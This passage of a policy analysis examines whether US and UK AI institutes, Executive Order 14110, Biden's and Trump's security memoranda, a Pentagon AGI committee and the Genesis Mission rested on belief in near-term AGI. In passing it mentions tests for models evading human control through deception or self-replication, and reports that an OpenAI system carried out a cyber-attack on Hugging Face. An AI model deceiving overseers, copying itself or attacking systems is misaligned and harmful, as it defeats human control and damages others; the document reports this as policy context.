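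The American centre's priorities changed more than its daily work did. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed them as spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, and keeping American systems secure and protected from adversaries. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the centre describes its subject as "demonstrable risks". That phrase would exclude dangers that exist only in forecasts. But the centre's scientists still examine unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and study whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. NIST also lists an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 and an agreement to help test AI before federal agencies buy it.

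Collin Burns lost his post as the centre's director within days of starting in April, after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

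By November the staff had begun reporting informally to the White House and the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). Some critics fear that the administration will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. NIST has still announced guidance, under the centre's newest name, on how companies should handle incidents during training and testing. But the centre has stopped reporting publicly on how safely particular models perform, and members of Congress began asking about that in August.

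The British government announced another £120 million for its AI safety institute on 24 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the decision to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, and to critical flaws that AI models had found in PHP, a widely used programming language. Governments and companies had taken websites offline because of those flaws two days before the announcement. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), ministers justified the wider package as a way to protect infrastructure and public services from cyber and biological threats, and to attract investment through better security.

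techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts that package at more than £415 million for AI security, including £165 million for work on biological threats and £130 million for two new cyber-defence schemes. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked the government to give the institute more money. OpenAI has made a similar request for the American centre. Companies that expect governments to test their models have reason to want competent testers, and they may also prefer voluntary testing to licensing.

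### What the institutes' survival reveals

Trump's advisers dismissed talk of imminent AGI in August 2025, but his administration has kept the American centre open. This is good evidence that testing models before release is useful to people who don't expect AGI soon, but much weaker evidence that they would have created the centre. By the time Trump took office, the government had already hired specialists and signed agreements with the companies. Closing the centre would have saved $10 million a year and left the Commerce Department without people who knew how to test a frontier model. An official who would never have proposed an institute in 2023 could easily decide to keep this one.

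Dropping the word "safety" from the institutes' names doesn't show that the original concern was insincere. A new government often renames its predecessor's projects, and "security" is easier to defend in a budget. The British institute has kept testing the most powerful models before release, which is what Sunak set it up to do. Its founders were concerned about more than AI escaping human control, so their successors have mostly been able to continue the existing work. The same tests can help assess both criminal misuse and loss of control. A model that can break into a network without help is dangerous in a criminal's hands and would be harder to contain if it began acting against its developers' wishes.

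Trump's officials kept the centre, which is compatible with almost any account of why Biden's officials founded it. We would have learned more if Trump's officials had closed it and explained that AGI was a fantasy, because that would have shown that they, at least, thought the centre depended on belief in AGI.

The case for expanding the American centre now rests largely on what AI systems have already done. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee that the centre could use more resources. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored a bill to make it permanent, said the centre would eventually need about $100 million a year, five times what his bill provides. He attributed the urgency to OpenAI's disclosure the same week that its own AI had carried out a cyber-attack on the software company Hugging Face.

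## US presidential directives and defence planning for advanced AI

The American safety institute could only ask companies to cooperate, but Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, let the government demand information from them. A year later Biden signed a national security memorandum on how the military and intelligence agencies should use and test advanced AI. The term AGI does not appear in the memorandum's public text or in the order's requirements for developers. It appears in a commission's advice to Congress and in a law creating a Pentagon committee, but neither required anything of an AI company.

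### What Executive Order 14110 required

The White House's order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required companies to report to the government if they were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was good at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to be good at them. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

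Companies had to report what training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the weights. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software flaws, attempts to influence events, and self-replication (a model's ability to make and spread copies of itself).

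The Commerce Department was supposed to define which models these duties covered. Until it did, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

Owners of computing clusters had to report them too, if the machines were in one data centre, had fast connections and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. That would take about 333,000 chips that each perform 300 trillion operations a second. Such a cluster could train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold in under 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40 per cent of full speed, which is more realistic for a large training run.

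Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours light regulation, called this an overreach because earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises. The order's separate rules on foreigners who train large models on American cloud computers relied on a national emergency over cyber-attacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. Both legal bases required the White House to show a danger to security, and a forecast of AGI would have done little to strengthen either.

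### Whether the order depended on AGI

Officials set the main threshold above every model then known to exist. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. If developers increased training computation fourfold each year, they would reach the threshold in about 14 months. Officials were therefore preparing for the next generation of models, which required them to expect another year or two of progress but not AGI. The order also directed the Energy Department to build tools for assessing "near-term extrapolations" of AI's capabilities, which suggests a similarly short horizon.

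The threshold for biological models has even less to do with AGI. A model trained mostly on DNA cannot do general work such as drafting contracts or debugging software. It might help someone design a pathogen, so even officials who never expected AGI would have had reason to want to know about it.

The provisions on deception and self-replication are better evidence that someone in the White House was thinking about much more capable AI. But before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had let outside testers check whether the model could copy itself, so officials could have taken the idea from companies' practice. Reporting the results would also have cost a company almost nothing compared with training the model, so an official who thought loss of control very unlikely could still have asked for the results as a precaution.

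Biden would almost certainly have signed some order on AI in 2023 even if no official had believed in near-term AGI. ChatGPT had made the subject urgent for politicians, and much of the order concerned fraud, discrimination, privacy and jobs. It is harder to tell whether the reporting duty depended on that belief. The duty's thresholds make sense only if larger training runs tend to produce more dangerous models, an assumption close to the belief about computing power behind the chip controls. Buchanan's expectation of something like AGI may have made him keener on the duty, but there is no evidence that it changed the threshold or the list of tests.

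Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as his party's election platform had promised. Whatever he thought about AGI, a Republican president had reason to revoke a Democratic order that made equity and civil rights one of its eight principles, so the revocation is very weak evidence about beliefs on either side. The figure of 10²⁶ remained in use after the revocation because California and New York included it in their own laws.

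### The "paradigm shift" memorandum

Section 4.8 of the 2023 order told officials to prepare a memorandum on AI and national security, which became the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Because the order required the memorandum, its publication in October 2024 is not separate evidence that officials expected AGI. But officials still had to decide what to put in it, and by then the idea that AGI was imminent had spread through Washington.

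The passage that comes closest to expressing a belief in AGI is near the beginning. The White House wrote that recent innovations had brought about "a paradigm shift within the AI field", which had occurred mostly outside government. It said that the new kind of AI depended on unprecedented concentrations of computing power, and that large language models were the clearest example, though the shift extended to a wider class of "increasingly general-purpose" systems. It concluded that the government urgently had to consider how such AI could transform national security.

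The next paragraph makes a cautious forecast. It attributes recent progress to better algorithms, more efficient hardware, growing investment and larger training datasets, describes these as showing "little sign of abating", and concludes that AI "may continue" to become more powerful and general. This wording is consistent with expecting AGI by 2028 or with expecting ten more years of better chatbots. Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure is similarly cautious, referring to powerful capabilities that "future frontier AI may possess".

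Buchanan, who worked on the memorandum, gave ChinaTalk a more mundane explanation of the line about a paradigm shift. He said many people at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would insist that they already did AI and had funded research on it in the 1980s, so the memorandum was meant to make clear that AI itself had changed. He wanted agencies to start using new commercial models soon after companies released them, including on classified networks, and to redesign their work around them. He compared this to factory owners having to rebuild their factories for engines and electricity.

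This explanation is plausible, because much of the memorandum told agencies to hire AI specialists, buy AI more quickly and share it with one another. However, Buchanan had an interest in presenting the document as practical, and he also expected something close to AGI. He probably both wanted the agencies to adopt existing models and thought they would soon regret being slow, because much better models were coming.

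### Tests and deadlines

The memorandum also directed several agencies to test models for dangers. The main deadlines, counted from the day Biden signed it, were as follows.

| Deadline | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | National Security Agency | Be able to run rapid classified tests of whether a model helps with cyber-attacks |
| 21 February 2025 | Energy Department | Seek the same ability for nuclear and radiological dangers |
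| 22 April 2025 | AI Safety Institute | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release |
| 22 April 2025 | AI Safety Institute | Issue guidance to developers on testing models and managing their risks |
| 22 May 2025 | Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological dangers |
| 21 July 2025 | AI Safety Institute | Send the president the first yearly report on its findings |

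Most of these tests concern weapons and hacking, which would be worth testing for even if AGI were fifty years away. The institute's list also included whether a model could carry out malicious acts by itself, and whether it could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. The last item is the best clue in the public text that the drafters were thinking about AGI, since many people who expect AGI soon think it will arrive when AI takes over AI research. However, the White House described the systems to be tested as "current and near-future", and it asked companies only for voluntary cooperation. Adding one question to a voluntary test takes little effort, so officials could have done it as a precaution without expecting AGI soon.

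The short deadlines may reflect Biden's approaching departure from office rather than a belief among officials that time was running out. An outgoing administration has good reason to set short deadlines if it hopes to commit its successor to its plans. In the public text, only the tasks with deadlines of 30 or 45 days were due before Biden left. The next set was due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump's inauguration. Buchanan said that the memorandum gave the agencies "a lot of top cover and direction" and that he and his colleagues were "all out by January".

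Competition with China could explain most of the memorandum even if officials did not expect AGI soon. The White House warned that the United States might lose ground to strategic competitors, and that American companies might soon be unable to match those competitors' spending on AI research without government support. It declared that bringing in skilled foreign workers was a national security priority and ordered agencies to help protect AI companies from foreign spies. A government might do much the same for any technology important to both its military and its economy.

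### What Trump's replacement kept

The memorandum outlasted the order that had commissioned it by more than sixteen months. On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which does not mention AGI either. In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), his administration said Biden's version was outdated, imposed "ideological mandates" and had left the military dependent on single vendors, but did not say that Biden's officials had been wrong about AGI.

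Trump's memorandum shares several instructions with Biden's, although Trump's advisers had called imminent AGI a distraction. Both tell agencies to bring in the newest commercial models quickly, build secure computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems", hire specialists, develop tests and help companies protect their models from theft. Trump's even tells them to prioritise research on making AI reliable and controllable. It has no equivalent of Biden's long programme of biological and chemical testing, or of his plans for international rules on AI.

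Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritising governance to prioritising speed of adoption. That is broadly right, but Biden's memorandum also pushed agencies to adopt AI faster, and the instructions on adoption changed least. Those instructions evidently did not require a belief in near-term AGI. The comparison is less informative about the parts Trump dropped, because a Republican administration had other reasons to dislike international rules and arranged for early access to frontier models in a separate order the same month. Trump's officials may also have come to take AGI more seriously by June 2026, after a year of rapid progress.

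### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the security implications of America's economic relations with China. In its annual report in November 2024, less than a month after Biden's memorandum, it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI, a term the White House had avoided. It also recommended that Congress give the government power to sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The commission defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence.

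This proposal for a crash programme makes sense only if AGI is within reach. The original Manhattan Project took about three years. If AGI is forty years away, the government would spend heavily on chips and data centres that would be obsolete decades before they were needed.

But this was a recommendation, and the commissioners would not have had to fund it or answer to voters for the spending. Their job is to examine the threat from China, so they could be expected to describe AI as a race regardless of when they thought AGI would arrive. Congress did not set up the programme, perhaps because its members doubted that AGI was near, or because they noticed that American companies were already racing to build it with their own money.

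Even officials who expected AGI did not necessarily want to rely on it so heavily. When Schneider suggested on ChinaTalk that relying entirely on superintelligence would be foolhardy, Buchanan replied that he would never advise a nation to stake its whole future on it, but that he would not advise one to give up its lead in AI either.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Thirteen months after the commission's report, Congress did pass a defence authorization act that mentions AGI. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) ordered the secretary of defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The committee is to write policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence".

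The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, whose members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must forecast how AI might develop, examine whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, plan defences against its use, and work out how human commanders could override AI. It must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

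By November 2026 there was no clear public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that the committee had met. It may have met unannounced, because the law requires only the report to be published. If the committee does not exist, the Pentagon has missed a legal deadline by more than seven months, which would suggest that its leaders do not think planning for AGI is urgent.

The idea came from Congress. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), which would have called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee and set the same April deadline. The compromise text, which DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported on in December, removed AGI from the name but kept it in the committee's duties. Negotiators may have wanted a name that covered more kinds of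 AI, or one that attracted less ridicule after that summer's retreat from talk of AGI.

Congress could pass the law without most members believing that AGI was near, or even having thought about it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, point out that the annual defence act is one of the few bills that Congress has to pass, and that this one contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Legislators who voted for it were mostly voting to fund the armed forces. ARI, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, counted the committee among five policy wins in the act. A few interested people could have been enough to get the committee included.

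The committee also requires very few resources for a government measure. If its thirteen named officials attend seven two-hour meetings before the end of 2027, it will take up 182 hours of their time, plus the work of their staff. Being slightly better prepared for AGI would justify that effort even if the chance of AGI by 2035 were 1 per cent. Some of the work would be useful even without AGI, since any model released next year may be "more advanced than any existing" one.

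The committee's research agenda covers "multiple time horizons" and includes ideas from cognitive science and neuromorphic computing, which uses chips modelled on the brain. This suggests that the law's drafters were not sure AGI was about to emerge from larger language models. If they had expected it in three years, they would have had less reason to include research that may take decades to mature. But a committee that disbands after two years is poorly suited to preparing for AGI that is decades away. The law seems most like a hedge by people who thought AGI might come soon and wanted the Pentagon to consider the possibility.

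Pentagon leaders talk mainly about using today's AI. Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 describes a race to stay ahead of America's adversaries in integrating commercial AI, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer and a statutory member of the new committee, argued along similar lines in September when he rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, he said that up to two million people a week were using the department's AI platform, whereas perhaps 80,000 had used AI at all before it was introduced. Competition with China and the wish for more effective forces explain that expansion well enough without a belief in near-term AGI.

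### Why planners mention AGI more openly

A rule for companies has to let each company tell whether it is covered. A developer can estimate whether its next model will use 10²⁶ operations, but it could argue for years about whether the model is an AGI. Section 1535 never defines AGI, and DefenseScoop had to use IBM's definition to explain the term to readers. The Pentagon committee can work without a definition in the law because it can decide what the term means at its first meeting.

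Opponents also look for weaknesses in binding rules. The objections to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act would have been much stronger if he had justified it by a technology that did not exist. Nobody is likely to challenge a committee that directs only Pentagon officials, so mentioning AGI in its mandate carried no legal risk and little political risk.

Military planners are also used to preparing for events they think improbable. They can plan for war on the Korean peninsula without expecting one, and officials can likewise set up a committee on AGI without expecting AGI. Lawfare notes that many of the act's other provisions deal with current AI, and that this was the one that covered future systems. It would have been strange for that provision to leave out AGI, the future system people talk about most.

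How openly a measure mentions AGI is therefore a poor guide to how much it depended on belief in AGI. The diffusion rule never gave AGI as its reason, but its restrictions on sales to friendly countries are easier to explain if some officials thought AGI was close. The committee's mandate mentions AGI repeatedly, but people who thought AGI had a small chance of arriving in their careers could have written it. The committee's report will be even harder to interpret if it uses the government's new name for AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the name more aspirational than accurate.

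## The Genesis Mission and federal support for computing power

The law that created the Pentagon's AI committee mentions AGI repeatedly but requires little more than meetings and a report. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, although President Trump's order launching it never mentions AGI. The Mission is meant to speed up scientific research with AI, which would be useful even if AGI were forty years away. Trump could therefore have launched it without any official believing in near-term AGI, but that belief might still have affected how fast officials moved or how much they spent.

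### What the order set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), on 24 November 2025. It directs the Energy Department to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that connects federal supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific datasets and AI models. Researchers will use the data to train scientific foundation models, which learn from material such as protein structures and can then serve many purposes within a field. The platform will also offer AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) and access to laboratories where robots perform experiments directed by an AI system.

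A search for a better battery material could use all of these. A foundation model trained on known materials might generate ten thousand candidates. An agent would simulate them on a supercomputer and keep the best fifty, which a robotic laboratory would make and test. The results would then go back into the model for another round.

The energy secretary, Chris Wright, is responsible for carrying out the order. He chose Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of IBM's research division, as the Mission's director. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides general leadership and brings in other agencies. The order gave them these deadlines:

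| Deadline | Days after the order | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | 60 | Propose at least 20 scientific challenges; Kratsios then has 30 days to review them |
| 22 February 2026 | 90 | Identify the computing resources available from government and industry |
| 24 March 2026 | 120 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 22 July 2026 | 240 | Review which laboratories could run experiments directed by AI |
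| 21 August 2026 | 270 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | One year | Report to the president, and again every year |

Most of these tasks produce a list, a plan or a review. Only the August deadline is for a working system, and the department merely has to "seek to demonstrate" one, if it has the money. Biden's national security memorandum also set deadlines of up to 270 days, so a timetable like this is weak evidence of when officials expected AGI.

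### Urgency without a forecast

The order does not contain the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence", or any forecast of what AI will be able to do by a given date. The closest it comes to a forecast is a promise of "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization".

This omission is weak evidence by itself, since officials who expected AGI might have kept the word out of a presidential order. But the order also gave the special adviser for AI and crypto a role in arranging partnerships with companies. David Sacks, who held that post, had called AGI overhyped three months earlier. It would be odd for the White House to hide a belief that one of its leading AI advisers had publicly dismissed.

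The order describes a race for global technology dominance and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". However, governments can hurry for many reasons. Wright and Kratsios also compared the Mission to the Apollo programme, which was urgent because of competition with the Soviet Union, not because anyone expected a moon landing to transform the economy.

Four days after the launch, Gil (2025), in *Under Secretary Gil’s Letter to the Community*, told the department's staff that "the one thing we don't have is time". He gave two reasons, the pace of the "computing revolution" and the strength of Chinese science, and urged his staff to act as if their lives depended on the Mission. He did not mention AGI. He may have exaggerated the urgency to motivate thousands of scientists, but if he believed AGI was near, he had little reason to leave out the most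 dramatic argument for moving quickly.

The Manhattan Project is also a natural comparison for this department, which grew out of it. Wright had been calling for a "Manhattan Project 2" in AI since February 2025, when he visited Oak Ridge, a laboratory the government founded for the original. Speaking there with Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, beside him, Wright said that AI was "hitting critical mass" and would change the world "in the next several years", according to the laboratory's own news service. But AI could change the world a great deal without matching people at most cognitive tasks, just by making software cheaper to write and drugs faster to find.

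The Mission also differs in design from the programme to race to AGI that a congressional commission proposed a year before the order. That programme would have had a single goal, like the original Manhattan Project. Gil's department has 26 challenges, in fields such as fusion, materials and quantum computing, and relies on private companies for the most capable general-purpose models. An administration trying to build AGI first would more likely have concentrated its computers on one model.

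### Doubling research in a decade

The Energy Department's main goal for the Mission is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering "within a decade". The department's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) announced this goal on the same day as the order, which does not include it. Gil added in his letter that the national laboratories should reach the goal in half that time.

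Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7.2 per cent a year, and doubling in five years requires about 14.9 per cent. Either would be remarkable for a whole country's research, but a modest goal for someone who expected AGI by 2030. The department has roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. Once an AI system could do their mental work, the department could in effect double their number by running 40,000 copies, as long as it had enough computers. That might take months, and the department could then add more copies.

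Research output would not rise as fast as the number of copies, because experiments take time. A drug trial has to wait for patients to recover or get worse, and a fusion company still has to build its reactor. An official could expect AGI by 2030 and still expect research output to only double by 2035. Officials also like targets they can meet. For both reasons, the ten-year goal is only weak evidence that the Mission's leaders don't believe in near-term AGI.

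The goal is not a careful forecast either. MeriTalk's *DOE to Unveil First Genesis Mission Awards July 22* (2026) reports that Carl Coe, the department's chief of staff, told a conference in June 2026 that the output of all American research could double in the next five years. The same month, Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reported that Gil had repeated the ten-year figure. Two senior people in one department would be unlikely to give timelines that differ by a factor of two if they were quoting an agreed projection.

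Gil made a much bolder claim about speed at the American Enterprise Institute in February 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that he described a future in which AI could accelerate research a hundredfold, with AI systems forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running simulations and analysing the results. He said this would have been science fiction five years earlier, and that progress in applying AI to science was faster than people thought.

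The hundredfold claim can be consistent with the goal of doubling. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, half of them spent on simulation and analysis and half on building and testing equipment. If AI makes the simulation and analysis a hundred times faster, that half shrinks to half a week. The other 50 weeks are unchanged, so the project takes 50.5 weeks and the researchers have roughly doubled their speed. Gil may have had something else in mind, but a person can hold both expectations without thinking that AI will replace scientists.

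### What the Mission's director expects of AI

Darío Gil seems to think that AI will not replace scientists. When Scientific American asked for his advice to young scientists, he told them to ignore the "AI luminaries and prognosticators" who predict that their expertise will become obsolete. He said that deep knowledge of a field remains essential because it gives direction to even the most powerful tools, and he compared AI and quantum computers to telescopes and microscopes. This is the clearest statement by anyone running the Mission on a question close to AGI, and in it Gil rejects a forecast that usually accompanies predictions of AGI.

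He had an obvious reason to say so, since a science official can't easily recruit young people while telling them machines will soon do their jobs. But his plans match his advice. According to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the Mission aims to train 100,000 scientists and engineers within a decade. A doctorate takes about five years, and its value to the government depends on the decades of work that follow. Training so many people would be a poor investment if AI could do most of that work by the early 2030s. Axios lists only two other dated goals, error-correcting quantum computers by 2028 and commercially viable fusion power in the 2030s, and gives no date for AGI.

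Gil has also complained that discussion of the Mission is "overly centric on the AI". In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, he said he was asking high-energy physicists to work out what AI meant for their own field, not telling them it was the most important thing in the world. Quantum computing is at least as prominent as AI in some of his accounts, which reflects his career at IBM and has little to do with AGI.

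Kratsios also made a conventional case for the Mission, telling Fox News on launch day that it was a chance for the United States to keep outpacing the world in science (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*). He, Wright, Gil and Coe all promoted the Mission energetically, and none of them connected it with AGI in these statements. They might have done so elsewhere or in private, but they evidently did not use AGI as an argument to win support.

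The government's vocabulary for AI has changed since October 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes software for mapping underground heat reservoirs as an "SI platform", although the researchers still call it AI in their project title. The department was following Trump's order on terminology from the previous month, so the phrase is not evidence of what its officials expected.

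### Predecessors

Federal scientists were using large computers for research long before the Mission, and the government had good reasons to add AI. Oak Ridge's Frontier became the first supercomputer to perform a billion billion calculations a second ("exascale") in 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Such machines take years to plan and build. The national laboratories had also published reports on AI in science before ChatGPT's release. Their interest therefore can't have come from the excitement about AGI that followed it.

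Gil's favourite example, AlphaFold, is older still. Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins learned from the Protein Data Bank, which Brookhaven National Laboratory helped to establish in 1971. Scientists took fifty years to determine about 200,000 structures by experiment, and AI then predicted more than 200 million in a few years. An official could conclude from that success alone that the government should prepare its other scientific data for AI. Doing so would make sense even if AI never learned to do unrelated work, such as drafting contracts.

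Wright's visit to Oak Ridge in February 2025 coincided with a one-day event in which scientists from nine national laboratories tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on their own research problems. The event was a trial of the approach to industry that the Mission later adopted.

The administration set out its broader plans in July 2025 in America's AI Action Plan. The Energy Department summarised the plan's aims as removing barriers to innovation, reducing dependence on foreign adversaries and making full use of American science. The plan called for "world-class scientific datasets", and McKenzie describes the Genesis Mission as a significant expansion of that idea. In the order, Trump cited the plan's support for AI-enabled science as a basis for the Mission. The Mission's immediate predecessor was therefore a general programme for technological leadership, from an administration that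 was already loosening its controls on chips.

### Money and results to late 2026

The order provided no money. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at the national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). The department then opened a competition that drew about 5,000 applications. In July 2026 it chose 278 teams, most of them small, and by 8 October it had 297 projects. Twelve of these shared $159 million for larger efforts, such as a computer model of an experimental fusion reactor and faster design of microchips for use in space.

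The figure of more than $5 billion comes from a White House statement of 22 July 2026, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). It covers commitments by more than 15 agencies to work on problems including childhood cancer and the electricity grid. The agencies are contributing datasets and facilities as well as research awards, so the total may not all be new money. The source of the Energy Department's share is also disputed. Gil rejects reports that his office has diverted funds from other research, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

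The $5 billion in federal commitments is a lot for a science programme but very little for a race to AGI. It is about half a per cent of what the United States spends on research and development in a year, which Gil puts at $1 trillion. He also expected private companies to invest more than $2 trillion in American computing and data centres over five years, and the federal commitments amount to a quarter of one per cent of that. Gil's answer to the difference in scale is to partner with companies, which have committed $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help.

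In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, Gil said that the Mission was "limited by funding" and called it "a decade-long endeavor". The White House had asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 financial year. Both chambers refused, and a Senate draft capped Genesis work across three offices at about $467.8 million, 39 per cent of the request. Neither figure is evidence that the people who control the budget think the next few years will decide who has AGI.

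The results so far are mostly tools and awards. The department published its 26 challenges on 12 February 2026 (Zhang 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*) and presented the platform on 22 July, a month ahead of the deadline. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, the presentation was a recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. The video showed a researcher choosing a company's AI model and starting work without waiting for a purchase order. Laboratory staff were especially proud of creating a single login for all participating institutions.

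According to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026), Oak Ridge's part in the Mission involves two new computing systems, Lux and Discovery. Discovery is not due for delivery until 2028. Teams at the laboratories have also prepared hundreds of datasets for AI to use. This work takes patience, and Gil says much more of it remains. The work will stay useful for decades if AI improves slowly.

### The Mission under longer timelines

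The administration would probably have launched something like the Genesis Mission even if everyone in it had expected AGI in the 2060s. The national laboratories had the computers and the data, AlphaFold had shown what AI could do for biology, and officials wanted to stay ahead of China. The Department of Energy also maintains the country's nuclear weapons. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* describes plans to use AI to design, test and certify weapons components faster, which the Pentagon would want regardless of when it expected AGI.

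Some features of the mission fit a belief in near-term AGI. An official who expected AI to match human researchers by 2030 might build robotic laboratories and organise datasets now, so that the AI would not have to wait while people ran slow experiments and cleaned up old data. Gil also wrote in his letter of pushing AI beyond its mastery of language and code into science and engineering, which would make it more general. But a laboratory director who only wanted to test more materials per week would ask for the same robots and datasets, and Gil's remarks about scientists make this ordinary motive more likely.

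Expectations about AI could have affected how quickly the Mission moved more than whether it existed. Gil was impressed by how much AI agents had improved in five years, and he might have moved more slowly if he had expected that progress to stop. But he could expect AI to be useful in research over the next few years while thinking that AGI was distant or silly. There is even less evidence that a belief in AGI made the Mission larger. Congress has limited its budget, and the White House never asked for as much money as a race to AGI would require.

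### Data centres

Decisions about data centres can be better evidence of when officials expect AGI than comparisons with the Manhattan Project. Suppose a data centre takes two years to build and its chips stay competitive for five. If an official approved it in January 2025, American companies could use it from 2027 to 2031. An official who expected AGI at the end of 2028 would care a great deal about a one-year delay, because it would halve the time companies could use the site before AGI arrived. An official who expected AGI in 2060 would not expect the same delay to affect who built it first.

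In his last week in office, Biden signed an order meant to speed up construction and power supply for AI data centers. The order is more likely than the Genesis Mission to have been influenced by belief in near-term AGI, because Buchanan, who held something close to that belief, was still Biden's adviser on AI. The diffusion rule of the same month also required American companies to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States, where the chips would need electricity.

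However, the rule's requirement and the companies' existing shortage of power gave officials practical reasons to find the electricity, whatever they expected from AI. The company heads who warned Buchanan about the pace of AI had also asked him for electricity, so it is hard to separate their forecast from their lobbying.

Ben Della Rocca, who worked on technology and national security at Biden's National Security Council, helped write the order. He discussed it in ChinaTalk's *Energy* with Arnab Datta and Tim Fist, two policy researchers whose proposals were meant to ensure that "AGI is invented in the USA". Their interest in the order does not show that its drafters shared that aim. They also discussed how to power training sites that need a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Officials who planned for sites of that size must have expected bigger training runs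 to remain worthwhile for several years, but that is a much weaker belief than expecting those runs to produce AGI.

David Turk, Biden's former deputy energy secretary, argued in written testimony to Congress in April 2025 that the United States should house as many AI data centres as possible, especially those that train the most advanced models (Turk, 2025). He gave economic and national security reasons, which would apply even if officials expected only better chatbots and military software.

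Trump's officials also wanted data centres quickly, and on 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for them. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* gives the purpose as building American capacity on American soil. Trump's White House supported faster permits even though its AI advisers doubted that AGI was near. Biden's officials could therefore have wanted them for the same commercial and strategic reasons, even if some also expected AGI soon.

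## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

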